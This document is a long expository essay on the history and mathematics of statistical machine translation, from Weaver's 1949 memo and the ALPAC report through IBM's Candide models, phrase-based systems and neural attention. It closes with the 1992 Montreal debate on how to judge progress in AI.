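# Statistical machine translation as progress in AI: data and scale versus understanding

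## Statistical machine translation and the first objections to it

In statistical machine translation, a program chooses words by probability. It estimates the probabilities from a large collection of texts paired with human translations, and it starts with little or no knowledge of grammar or meaning. IBM researchers began work on the method in 1987. It later became the leading approach in the field, and Google Translate used it for most of the service's first decade, until neural networks began to replace it in 2016.

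Since 1988 people have disagreed about whether statistical machine translation is progress in artificial intelligence. Some consider it an advance, perhaps even a step towards general AI, meaning a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Others consider it a useful trick that relies on plenty of text and fast computers, without any understanding of what a sentence means. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have revived the disagreement because their abilities also come mainly from text and computing power.

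### Rules, counts and networks

In rule-based translation, people write a bilingual dictionary and a set of grammar rules by hand. The program analyses the source sentence with the rules, looks up the words and assembles a sentence in the other language. When it gets a construction wrong, someone has to notice and write another rule. In *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation*, Way quotes the Japanese researcher Makoto Nagao as saying that nobody can write a complete grammar, and that when a translation fails nobody is sure which rule to change.

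A statistical system starts from a parallel corpus, a collection of texts paired with their translations. The classic example is Hansard, the record of the Canadian parliament, which by law exists in both English and French. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) describes how IBM obtained about 100 million English words of Hansard, with the corresponding French, and extracted some three million sentence pairs. A program can use such pairs to estimate a translation model, which gives the probability of one sentence as a translation of another. The system also needs a language model, which gives a probability to any sequence of words in the output language, so that "strong tea" scores higher than "powerful tea". Brown and colleagues suggested thinking of the translation model as supplying possible words and the language model as supplying a possible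 order for them. The early systems worked with single words, while later phrase-based systems worked with short runs of words and so could translate an idiom as a unit.

Neural machine translation also learns from a parallel corpus, but it replaces the separate models with one neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in the source sentence and produces the translation one word or word piece at a time. Training adjusts the numbers until the output comes close to what human translators wrote. A large language model is also a neural network, and it can translate even though most of its training text isn't translation. It learns to predict the next word or word piece in enormous amounts of ordinary writing, and then usually gets further training in following instructions.

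### From codebreaking to the ALPAC report

The statistical idea is older than any working translation program. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, had been considering it since about 1945 and set it out in a memorandum, *Translation*, in July 1949. He proposed that a Russian article is "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols" (Weaver, 1949). He drew on a wartime story about another mathematician, who had deciphered a message of about 100 words without knowing Turkish or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver guessed that the method relied on the frequencies of letters and letter combinations, and that all languages share some such regularities.

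Researchers soon recognised a fallacy in the analogy, as the field's historian Hutchins (1999) relates. The problem is partly visible in the anecdote, where the codebreaker finished with a page of Turkish that he still couldn't read.

Weaver's argument about ambiguity was stronger. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and a reader who sees one word at a time cannot tell which. If the reader can also see N words on either side, the meaning becomes clear once N is large enough. Weaver pointed out that how large N must be is a question about the statistics of language that researchers could answer. He also recognized that a dictionary of every phrase 2N+1 words long would be far too big for any computer of the time. He thought perfect translation was almost surely impossible, but that a process with a known percentage of error was almost surely achievable.

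But Weaver thought the most promising route was to translate through a universal language beneath the particular ones. He compared speakers of different languages to people in tall closed towers who shout across to each other when they could walk down to a shared basement. The founding document of the statistical approach therefore also contains the hope that critics later held against that approach, that a translator should work from what languages have in common.

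In the early 1950s, researchers with weak computers and little help from linguists tried word-for-word dictionaries and statistical methods, according to Hutchins in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*. Better computers and new work on syntax soon led researchers to hand-written rules instead. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated machine translation on simple sentences, which persuaded the public and sponsors that good translation was a few years away.

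In 1964, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation were paying for most machine translation research in the United States, and they wanted to know what progress it had made. That year the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

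After eight years of work, the Georgetown project had needed people to correct its machine's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. In one test, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics texts worked 21 percent more slowly than those reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee also printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and two others gave both "onion" and "bow" for the same word, leaving the reader to choose.

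Hutchins (2014) gives the usual summary of ALPAC's findings: machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive. Whether it was twice as expensive depends on the comparison. The Air Force's machine translations, with human correction, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for its outside contractors and $40 for its own staff translators. They cost about double only when compared with the government's central translation service, at $16 per 1,000 English words. ALPAC's finding that there was no shortage of translators probably hurt the case for machine translation more. The central service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month, so there was little reason to spend heavily on mechanising such a small trade.

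Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, thought the committee might leave the field with "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". According to Hutchins in *Machine Translation*, most funding did stop for about a decade, and when research revived in the 1980s it still focused mostly on rules.

### The 1988 review

The people who brought statistics back to machine translation came from outside the field. Fred Jelinek, an information theorist, ran IBM's speech recognition group, which had done well by treating speech as a problem of probabilities. On walks after lunch, he and his colleague Robert Mercer discussed where else the method might work. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that they came up with machine translation and the stock market. The group started on translation from French into English in 1987, although none of its members spoke French.

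Their first paper, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988), went to COLING, the International Conference on Computational Linguistics. They said openly that they would not use any intermediate step that encodes the "meaning" of the source text, and they said very little about grammar. They conceded that there were "many weighty objections" which only a working machine could refute, and they did not have one yet. The project was less than a year old, and they could show only intermediate results on matching words and putting them in order.

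An anonymous reviewer of the paper replied on 1 March 1988. Jelinek printed four sentences of the review in the text of a speech accepting a lifetime award. The reviewer granted that Weaver had recognised the validity of a statistical approach as early as 1949, but said that the approach "was universally recognized as mistaken by 1950", citing a 1986 history of the field by Hutchins. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was "simply beyond the scope of COLING".

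Jelinek calls this a rejection review, but COLING accepted the paper and published it in the proceedings of its Budapest meeting. Way credits the acceptance to the programme chair, Eva Hajičová, and her advisers, including Nagao. Peter Brown, the paper's first author, still had the review on his office wall after 14 years in finance.

The review gets the history wrong. Hutchins, whom it cites, later wrote that statistical methods were among the first that researchers tried in the early 1950s and that they disappeared only in the early 1960s. Brown and colleagues answered the rest of the charge in 1990, arguing that the real obstacles had been slow computers and a lack of machine-readable text, not theory. By then computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950. Brown made the point more briefly to an audience in 2013, saying that the reviewer should have written that "the force of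 crude computers" is not science (Brown and Mercer, 2013, *Twenty Years of Bitext*). Still, some doubt was reasonable, because the paper under review contained no translations.

### How the field came round

Brown got much the same reception in person. Way collected the memories of people who heard Brown present the work at a 1988 conference on translation methods. Pierre Isabelle remembered that the audience shook their heads and grunted in disbelief, and that nobody could ask a technical question because nobody had followed the mathematics. Harold Somers, who sat next to Brown on the panel, thought someone had probably asked where the linguistic intuition was and been told there wasn't any. Walter Daelemans recalled that a group from Leuven, then working on the European Community's large rule-based project, laughed the idea off as a rehash of word-by-word translation. He added that this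 was probably fair at the time. Isabelle also believed that Brown had promised to eradicate rule-based research, but Brown denies this and says he wanted a debate.

Some of the hostility came from linguistic theory. *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who wrote in 1969 that "the notion 'probability of a sentence' is an entirely useless one". Ney, himself a champion of statistical methods, says most experts in language processing and AI believed Chomsky. Jelinek probably added to the hostility by liking to say that his error rate went down every time he fired a linguist. Mercer confirmed in 2013 that Jelinek did say this and that it was true. But the IBM group didn't reject linguistics on principle. "We just didn't know any linguistics," Brown said on the same occasion, and the group added French verb tables and simple grammatical transformations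 as soon as they saw a use for them.

By 1992, when a conference in Montreal set the two camps against each other, people were at least listening. Wilks (1993) judged that IBM's system had done better than many sceptics thought possible, though it hadn't caught up with Systran, an established commercial program. According to Way, the statistical approach became dominant within a decade or so, and its practitioners no longer bothered to explain themselves to anyone else.

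Brown and Mercer left IBM in 1993 for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies and stopped following machine translation. Twenty years later, Brown's daughter mentioned that she was translating Chinese documents for a summer job by running them through Google Translate and correcting the results. Brown and Mercer told this story with some amazement at an event where Franz Och of Google also explained that the company's language model now used sequences of five words instead of four. Brown had expected something cleverer by then, and he described this as "really the crude force of computers."

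Google began moving Google Translate to neural networks in 2016. The next year its researchers designed the transformer, the type of network that nearly all large language models now use, and first tested it on translation.

### Three questions in one dispute

"Not science" is an odd complaint to make about a translation program, because it leaves open whether the program translates. People in this dispute tend to mix up three questions: whether the method is useful, whether anyone learns anything about language from it, and whether it is a step towards general AI. Later sections cover the evidence on each.

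ALPAC mainly examined usefulness, which is the easiest of the three to settle because it depends on cost, speed and whether readers can follow the result. An answer also goes out of date. The committee's verdict on the systems of 1966 does not tell us whether machine translation is useful to Brown's daughter for her Chinese documents.

ALPAC considered the effect on linguistics by far the most important outcome of the translation work, and it wanted the government to support linguistics "as science", whatever that did for practical translation. A 2008 blog post, *can be aptly compared with challenges*, argues that the committee predicted the opposite of what happened, since machine translation was making remarkable progress while linguists who used computers and large corpora were still the exception. Hutchins holds that machine translation isn't a theoretical science, only the application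 of various methods to a practical task. If so, the reviewer of 1988 was right that the work wasn't science but wrong to treat that as an objection. Mercer would have accepted neither view. He thought the Hansard records were a good place to investigate meaning, because he took the French on one side to be the meaning of the English on the other.

Whether better machine translation is progress towards general AI depends on what good translation requires. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that fully automatic translation of high quality was not feasible even in principle. In 1964 Victor Yngve of MIT, whose words ALPAC reprinted, wrote that machines would translate adequately only when they could "understand" the text, and he insisted that he meant the word. He was talking about grasping meaning; whether a machine could have conscious experience is a separate question. If Yngve was right,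 a program that translates well has shown some understanding, and every gain in quality is progress towards a more general intelligence. But the IBM group set out to translate with no representation of meaning. If such a system succeeds, either translation never needed understanding, or some of what people call understanding can come from counting words.

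## How a system learns to translate by counting

Knight's *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Machine Translation* includes an exercise in which the reader translates sentences without knowing what any of the words mean. It gives twelve sentences in an invented language, Centauri, each with its translation into another, Arcturan. The word "ghirok" occurs in two of the Centauri sentences, and "hilat" occurs only in the Arcturan versions of those two, so the words probably match. Each match leaves fewer possible partners for the remaining words, and the reader gradually builds a small dictionary. To translate a new Arcturan sentence, the reader looks up the words and then arranges their Centauri equivalents, preferring to put words side by side if they also appear that way in other Centauri text.

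Knight then reveals that Centauri is English in disguise and Arcturan is Spanish. A reader who has done the exercise has translated "la empresa tiene enemigos fuertes en Europa" as "the company has strong enemies in Europe" and put the adjective in the correct place, without knowing that the sentence was about a company.

Knight admits that the data was contrived. Only two of the 27 Centauri words are ambiguous, while almost all English words are, and the puzzle needs two of the twelve sentence pairs to have a single solution. The method also can't choose between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Still, IBM's system worked in much the same way, using probabilities instead of the reader's hunches and a parliament's records instead of twelve sentence pairs.

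### Why the formula runs backwards

Call the French sentence f. The program has to find the English sentence e that is most probable given f, or in symbols the e with the highest Pr(e|f). Brown and colleagues did not estimate that probability directly. They rewrote it with Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability:

Pr(e|f) = Pr(e) × Pr(f|e) / Pr(f)

The French sentence stays the same while the program compares English candidates, so Pr(f) makes no difference to the ranking and can drop out. That leaves

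best e = argmax Pr(e) × Pr(f|e)

where "argmax" means the e that makes the product largest. Pr(e) comes from the language model, and is high for anything that reads like English, whatever the French was. Pr(f|e) comes from the translation model, and is high when the English words account for the French ones. In 1993 Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, named this the "Fundamental Equation of Machine Translation".

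IBM's system translated French into English by estimating how English turns into French. Its translation models were crude and gave plenty of probability to scrambled French, but this did little harm because the French sentence was already there and the program didn't have to write one. An equally crude model that went straight from French to English would have produced scrambled English. The reversed formula leaves English word order to the language model.

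The translation model still affects the choice of words. Knight's example is the Spanish verb "subrayar", which can mean "underline" or "emphasize". Spanish speakers usually use "acentuar" for "emphasize", so Pr(subrayar|emphasize) is low and "Underline it" scores higher than "Emphasize it".

The 1993 paper concedes that the equation is "fanciful at best" as a picture of what human translators do. People surely understand the French first and then put the meaning into English. The paper argues that the equation is still adequate, because Pr(f|e) is just an enormous table with one number for every pair of passages, and the right numbers would give translations of any desired quality. This is true but doesn't establish much, since nobody could ever fill in the table. The important question is how close a program can get to the right numbers from the text that exists, which Brown and colleagues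 regarded as an empirical question rather than a philosophical one.

### Predicting the next word from the last two

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given all the words before it. Long histories almost never recur, so there are too few examples to count. An n-gram model therefore uses only the last few words. A bigram model predicts each word from the one before it, and a trigram model from the two before it. In Knight's collection of English text, "Arabian" occurs 471 times and "oil" follows it 62 times, so the bigram probability of "oil" after "Arabian" is 62/471, or 13 percent. After "Arabian oil", the next word is "minister" in 8 cases out of 25, or 32 percent.

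A trigram that never appears in the training text has a count of zero, and a single zero makes the whole product zero, however good the sentence. This happens all the time, even with a lot of text. *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, published by Berger, Brown and colleagues in 1994, describes IBM's full-scale French-English system. Its training text contained about 75 million different trigrams, and 54 million of them occurred exactly once. When most of the trigrams in a text occur only once, a great many other good ones won't occur at all.

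The remedy is smoothing, which moves some probability from sequences that the program has seen to those it hasn't. Candide used a weighted average of four estimates for a word z after the words x and y:

Pr(z|x y) = a × T(z|x y) + b × B(z|y) + c × U(z) + d / V

T, B and U are the estimates from counts of trigrams, bigrams and single words. V is the size of the vocabulary, and the weights a to d add up to one. If "found riches in" never appears in the training text, the program can fall back on how often "in" follows "riches", or on how common "in" is.

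Brown and colleagues tested how much word order such a model captures by cutting up English sentences and having the program put the words back in order. They used 38 sentences of fewer than 11 words and a trigram model, which works with only three words at a time. The program restored 24 sentences exactly and another eight with their meaning intact, or 84 percent in total. The other six were nonsense. For example, "In our organization research has two missions" became "In our missions research organization has two". The researchers were sure that longer sentences would have gone worse.

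### Matching words that nobody has matched

The translation model requires matching each French word to the English word it came from, which the IBM group called an alignment. In the pair "John loves nobody" and "Jean n'aime personne", the word "nobody" lines up with both "n'" and "personne". The number of French words that an English word produces is its fertility, so "nobody" has a fertility of 2. In "John does beat the dog" and "Le chien est battu par Jean", "does" has a fertility of 0 and "beat" a fertility of 2, for "est battu". No English word produces "par", so the model matches it to an imaginary null word. The probability of the alignment is the product of the fertility probabilities, the word translation probabilities, such as Pr(chien|dog), and the distortion probabilities for each word's position in the sentence.

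The program could have estimated all of these probabilities by counting if somebody had marked the alignments in the Hansard sentences, but nobody had. It needed good word probabilities to work out the alignments, and alignments to count the word probabilities, and it started with neither. IBM got around this with expectation-maximisation, or EM, a method it took from speech recognition. The program starts with a guess at the probabilities, however poor, and uses it to work out how likely each alignment is. It then counts the links between words, giving more weight to those in likelier alignments, and uses the counts as its next guess.

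The 1993 paper sets out five models of growing complexity, and Model 1 is simple enough to work through by hand. It ignores word order and treats all alignments as equally likely at the outset, so it only has to learn the word translation probabilities, written t(French word|English word). The example here uses a corpus of just two pairs, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower", and leaves out the null word. There are three French words, so every t starts at 1/3.

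In each round, the system divides one unit of credit for each French word among the English words in the same pair, in proportion to the current values of t. At first all the values are equal, so each English word gets half. "The" gets 1/2 from "la" in each pair, 1/2 from "maison" and 1/2 from "fleur". Dividing by its total of 2 raises t(la|the) to 1/2 and lowers t(maison|the) and t(fleur|the) to 1/4. "House" gets 1/2 from "la" and 1/2 from "maison", so both of its probabilities become 1/2.

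In the second round, "maison" has a t of 1/4 with "the" and 1/2 with "house", so 1/3 of its credit goes to "the" and 2/3 to "house". The credit from "la" is still split evenly. "The" now has 1 from "la" and 1/3 each from "maison" and "fleur", for a total of 5/3, so t(la|the) is 1 divided by 5/3, or 0.6. "House" has 1/2 from "la" and 2/3 from "maison", for a total of 7/6, so t(maison|house) is 2/3 divided by 7/6, or 4/7.

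| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t(la\|the) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1 |
| t(maison\|the) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| t(la\|house) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0 |
| t(maison\|house) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 1 |

The numbers for "flower" and "fleur" change in the same way as those for "house" and "maison". "The" occurs with three French words and "house" with only two, so after one round "house" is the likelier source of "maison". As "maison" shifts towards "house", "la" makes up a larger share of the counts for "the", and from the third round on this also shifts "la" from "house" to "the". These shifts depend on the contrast between the two pairs. With only "la maison" and "the house", all four probabilities would stay at 1/2.

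A round of EM never lowers the probability that the model gives to the training text. Brown and colleagues proved in 1993 that for Model 1 this probability has a single peak, so any starting guess without zeros leads to the same result. At the peak in the example, "the" always translates to "la", "house" to "maison" and "flower" to "fleur".

Even with this perfect dictionary, Model 1 writes poor French. Given "the house" and a length of two words, it would produce "la maison", "maison la", "la la" and "maison maison" with a probability of one quarter each. The reversed formula makes such crudeness tolerable, and the later models reduce it. Model 2 accounts for word positions, Model 3 adds fertility, and Model 4 makes it easier for words that belong together to move together. Model 5 stops assigning probability to impossible results, such as two words in the same place. Unlike Model 1, the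 later models can get stuck at a poor solution, so each starts from numbers that a simpler model has already learned.

Brown and colleagues used 1,778,620 sentence pairs from Hansard. With 42,005 English and 58,016 French words, there were 2.4 billion possible translation probabilities, and the program started them all at 1/58,016. After twelve rounds, about 1.7 million were still above the cut-off, or about 39 French words for each English word. One pair of sentences, about the cost of collecting fees, had 1.9 × 10^25 possible alignments. For Models 1 and 2, the group found an algebraic shortcut to account for every alignment without listing them all, but for the later models the program used only the more probable ones.

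### "Hear, hear" and the first translations

Some of the translations the program learned are in any dictionary. In an experiment with 40,000 sentence pairs, which Brown and colleagues reported in 1990, "the" usually became "le" or "la", and "not" usually became two words, "ne" and "pas". But "hear" became "bravo" with a probability of 0.992, while the usual French verb, "entendre", got only 0.005. English-speaking members of the Canadian parliament shout "Hear, hear!" in approval of a speech, and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" The model also gave "hear" a fertility of 0, meaning it produced no French word, slightly more than half the time and a fertility of 1 otherwise, because the two words in "Hear, hear!" usually correspond to a single "Bravo!"

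The entry is correct for Hansard, and few dictionaries would have included it. But the table contains nothing about cheering and doesn't distinguish a cheer from the ordinary verb. The program would have had very little basis for choosing "hear" when translating a French sentence about hearing a noise.

To translate, the program has to search for the best English sentence, but there are too many to try them all. It builds translations piece by piece, keeping a list of the most promising partial ones and extending those. This search can miss the best sentence. When a good human translation scored higher under the formula than the program's output, the group knew the search had missed a better sentence. If the output scored higher and was still wrong, the error came from the models' probabilities. According to Berger and colleagues, only 5 percent of Candide's errors were search errors, so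 nearly all came from the models.

In a small translation test in 1990, Brown and colleagues limited the English vocabulary to the 1,000 most common words in Hansard and the French to 1,700. They trained the translation model on 117,000 sentence pairs that used only those words, and used a bigram language model. They then translated 73 new French sentences. Four results matched the official translation exactly, 18 gave the same meaning in other words, and 13 were legitimate translations of the French but differed in meaning from the official version. The group counted all 35 as reasonable, a success rate of 48 percent, which would fall to 30 percent without the last 13. Of the rest, 11 were grammatical but wrong, and 27 were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available" for "You need all the help you can get".

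The group graded its own output and acknowledged that the 1,000-word task was very simple. Still, correcting the translations took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 for typing the official ones from scratch, and the translation model had learned from only about one percent of the available pairs.

### The grammar that IBM put back

More text could not easily fix some of the faults. The program treated "va", "vais" and "vont", all forms of the French verb for "go", as unrelated words, so what it learned about one did not help with the others. The verb "manger", to eat, has 39 forms, but only 13 appear in the 29 million French words the group used in 1993. The models also translated each English word separately, so they couldn't treat "to go" as a unit that produces "aller". They had the same problem with phrases like "high and dry", which has one French translation for a boat and another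 for a person.

So IBM began to add grammar. *Analysis, Statistical Transfer, and Synthesis in Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) describes a system that rewrites French into a simplified intermediate French, translates that statistically into intermediate English, and turns the result into ordinary English. The rewriting splits each verb into an infinitive and a marker for its tense and person, so "mangeons" and "mange" both become "manger" plus a label. It joins "ne" and "pas" into one word, turns questions into statements with a question marker at the end, and moves adjectives in front of their nouns, as in English. It also labels some words with a sense, which the program derives from statistics. For example, "prendre" gets one label when it means taking one's own car and another when it means making one's own decision.

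Many of the rules worked badly. The one for English questions succeeded about 40 percent of the time, and the one for "ne" and "pas" about 75 percent. The group kept whatever improved the output. The simpler system translated 39 out of 100 short Hansard sentences acceptably, and the system with the added steps translated 60. Both had trained on the same 1.8 million pairs, so the gain came from the added steps. Nobody knows which steps produced it, because testing them separately would have meant retraining the system each time, which would have taken too many resources.

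Candide kept this design and extended it. Its rules replaced names and numbers with markers and translated them separately. The rules also rewrote "my aunt's pen" as "dummy-article pen 's my aunt", which lines up word for word with "le stylo de ma tante". For the 2,000 most common English words, Candide also let the translation depend on context, so "run" could be translated differently in "run the program" and "run the race". On the group's own test of 100 sentences, the number of correct translations rose from 45 in 1992 to 62 in 1993.

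Candide, the best of the IBM systems, relied mostly on probabilities learned by counting, but it also used knowledge that people supplied. The IBM group had gone through the 40,000 most frequent English words to decide which ones take capital letters, its grammatical tagger had learned from millions of words that people had labelled, and people wrote the reordering rules. Knight was therefore too generous when he wrote that Candide performed as well as the best commercial systems "with no hand-built knowledge bases".

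### Phrases in place of words

A decade later, researchers handled "to go" and "high and dry" more simply, by storing translations of whole phrases. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, started from the word alignments that the IBM models produce. They aligned each sentence pair in both directions, reconciled the two results, and collected every pair of word sequences whose words lined up only with each other. They calculated the probability of a phrase translation by dividing the number of times the two phrases occurred together by the number of times the phrase that the model translates from occurred with any partner. To translate, the program cuts the source sentence into phrases, looks up each one, reorders the results and uses a trigram language model to help choose among the possible translations.

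A "phrase" here is any run of words, even if it isn't a grammatical unit. German "es gibt" literally means "it gives" but translates as "there is", and neither is a grammatical unit. Koehn and colleagues tried restricting the table to grammatical phrases. This removed more than 80 percent of the entries and made the translations worse, even worse than those of the word-based system. They also found that phrases of up to three words were enough for top performance.

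BLEU is an automatic score for how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. From French into English, IBM's Model 4 scored 0.279 and the phrase-based system scored 0.329. The phrase-based system also scored higher in all the other language pairs reported, including Finnish and Chinese into English.

Even so, the program used only a few words of context at a time. Knight reports that the early IBM system ranked "people with luggage is here" above "people with luggage are here". A trigram model cannot correct this, because it predicts the verb from only the two words before it, "with luggage". A phrase table extends the context by another word or two. Like the IBM dictionary, it also stores "va" and "vont" separately, unless someone adds rules like Candide's. The table only connects words to other words. In Knight's sentence "John saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York",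 a reader knows who was flying because canyons don't fly. A phrase-based system can represent that fact only through the scarcity of sentences in which canyons fly.

### What neural translation changed

Neural systems replaced the tables with vectors, which are lists of numbers. The network learns a vector for each word during training. Words used in similar ways can end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns about "va" can carry over to "vont" without anyone writing a rule.

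Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used one network to read an English sentence word by word and compress it into 8,000 numbers. A second network then wrote the French, predicting each word from those numbers and the French words it had already written. They described the second network as essentially a language model conditioned on the source sentence. IBM had run the formula backwards so that it could use a separate language model, because its translation models couldn't produce well-formed sentences. A network that takes all its own earlier words into account can do both jobs, so it no longer needs the backwards formula and can directly estimate the probability of the translation given the source.

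Five such networks, combined, scored 34.8 BLEU (now on a scale of 100) on a standard English-French test, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. Sutskever and colleagues said this was the first time a purely neural system had clearly beaten a phrase-based one on a large task. The best system of any kind scored 37.0. Sutskever and colleagues also noticed that the network gave similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, and that switching a sentence between active and passive changed its vector little. They showed this with only a few examples. Nobody had told the network to group sentences by meaning, but training on translations encourages this because translations are paraphrases of their sources.

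Squeezing a sentence of any length into a fixed number of values causes trouble. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, gave a network of this kind a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". By the end it had lost the thread, and wrote that the right depended on "son état de santé", the state of his health. Their solution was attention. The network keeps a separate vector h for every source word, which also carries information about the words around it. Before writing the i-th word of the translation, it scores each source position j for relevance, converts the scores into weights α that add up to one, and forms the weighted sum

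c_i = α_i1 × h_1 + α_i2 × h_2 + … + α_in × h_n

and uses c_i to predict the next word. The weights amount to a soft version of IBM's alignments. In "the man", a strict alignment would link "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme", but the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun. With attention the network could draw on both English words, and it wrote "l'homme".

On the same data, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and the scores no longer dropped for long sentences. With longer training, Bahdanau and colleagues reached 28.5, still below the phrase-based system's 33.3, largely because the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored slightly higher than the phrase-based system, 36.2 to 35.6.

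The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, dispenses with word-by-word reading and relies on attention throughout. Every word in the sentence can draw on every other word in the same sentence. The network computes three vectors for each word, a query, a key and a value, and combines them as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ compares each word's query with every word's key, and d is the number of entries in each of those vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Each word's new vector is then the weighted sum of all the values, so it can draw on related words at any distance, as with "people" and "are". *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) gives the example of the pronoun "it", whose vector takes in information from the rest of the sentence as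 it passes through the layers of the network.

Large language models learn to translate without a parallel corpus, partly from passages that happen to appear in two languages, which *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) calls "incidental bilingualism". Developers can then train them further on translation. State-of-the-art systems are now built on such models, according to *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026). The older design, with one part that reads and another that writes, is still in use. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, builds one system with that design and one with the newer design, both starting from a general language model.

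The training objective has changed much less than the models. IBM's program adjusted its tables to make the human translations in Hansard as probable as possible. Sutskever and colleagues did the same for their own corpus by adjusting 384 million numbers in each of their networks. A large language model's basic task is to predict the next word, as IBM's trigram model did, but using far more than the two preceding words.

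## Standards for judging progress in AI

People who disagree about whether statistical translation is progress often agree on what the systems can do but disagree about what should count as progress. Five standards come up often: whether a system is useful, whether it explains anything, whether it works the way people think, how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and how efficiently it learns. A system can do well by one standard and badly by another, and people often switch standards mid-argument without noticing.

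### Whether something works

In June 1992 about 150 people went to Montreal for a conference on the split in machine translation research. The organisers called those who wrote rules based on linguistic theory "rationalists" and those who worked from large collections of text "empiricists". Robert Mercer of IBM gave the empiricists' keynote, "Rationalist MT: another cargo cult or just plain snake oil?" According to Hutchins's report in MT News International (1992), Mercer said that empiricists didn't worry about philosophy, only about whether something works.

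*Statistical Methods Gaining Ground* (Whitecomb, 1992) reports that Mercer also predicted rationalist methods would be "on the scrapheap five years from now". He cited speech recognition, where IBM's results had improved dramatically once probabilities replaced rules about sounds. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University objected that speech recognition was hardly a success. Mercer replied that it was an incredible success compared with rationalist speech recognition. By that standard, a system can succeed by outperforming the alternative, even if it isn't good enough for anyone to use. When Carbonell's colleague Sergei Nirenburg asked how IBM would deal with its 15 percent error rate, Mercer answered, according to Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992), "I don't know whether MT will be a success or not."

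The conference closed with a mock medieval disputation, in which four researchers argued for methods they did not practise. Margaret King moderated. In *Whether Something Works*, Mitchell quotes the disputation from an audio recording.

Graeme Hirst and Ronald Kaplan spoke for the empiricists. Hirst called the intuitions of linguists "inherently flaky and completely unreliable", but he didn't want to copy IBM either. He said researchers who wanted to build a computer translator should "study translators, and not translations". Kaplan complained that rule-based programs failed catastrophically when they should have gotten gradually worse as their input got harder.

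Kenneth Church of AT&T, who worked on statistical methods, spoke for the rationalists with Geoffrey Sampson. Church said that the other side was offering a free lunch that wasn't any good, and that "their wrong answers are quite cheap." Sampson pointed out that the labels mixed up two issues: whether people are born with knowledge of grammar, which is a question about human nature, and whether to give a program what people already know about language, which is a question of engineering. Sampson thought it foolish not to give a program that knowledge. IBM's program had to learn from the Canadian parliamentary records that "starred" corresponds to "marquées d'un astérisque", which any translator could have supplied.

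Hirst then asked his own partner, Kaplan, how anyone could tell whether such a complicated system had succeeded if nobody could comprehend its inner workings. Kaplan replied that one compares how the system behaves with how people behave. He thought it crazy to suppose that anybody would ever chart everything on the inside. Martin Kay, the adjudicator, thought the empiricists were leaving out half of the behaviour, because they studied texts and ignored how people interpret and react to them.

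The two camps were closer than the debate suggested. Most speakers expected future systems to mix methods, as Wilks argued in the rationalists' keynote. Steve Richardson of Microsoft complained in Language Industry Monitor's *TMI ’92* (1992) that this should have been the headline of Whitecomb's article, since IBM was already adding linguistic information to its system.

### Good uses for poor translation

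*Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (Church and Hovy, 1991) argued that poor translation can be valuable if someone finds the right use for it. After reviewing the literature on evaluation, Church and Hovy concluded that a system's success depends heavily on the application. One survey gave a success rate of 80 percent for Météo, which translated Canadian weather forecasts, and of 45 to 85 percent for Metal, which translated unrestricted text. The figures look similar even though Météo had nearly solved its narrower problem and Metal was still far from solving its own.

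The most obvious use of machine translation, having professional translators correct the output, had gone badly. In a Canadian government trial of Weidner, a commercial system, working with the machine took 27 percent longer than translating by hand, even excluding machine time and the final dictionary update. None of the translators wanted to continue. In one text, the program had put a French article before every item in a long list of crop varieties, and someone had to delete all the articles.

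Readers were much more forgiving of machine translation than ALPAC was. From 1963 to 1973, scientists at research centres in Ispra, Italy, and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, read uncorrected output from the Georgetown system. In a survey, they judged 21 percent of it unintelligible and said it took almost twice as long to read as a text written in English. Yet 96 percent had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so, and 87 percent preferred it to human translation if the human version took three times as long to arrive. ALPAC's objection to the cost of correcting Georgetown's output did not apply to these readers, who used it uncorrected.

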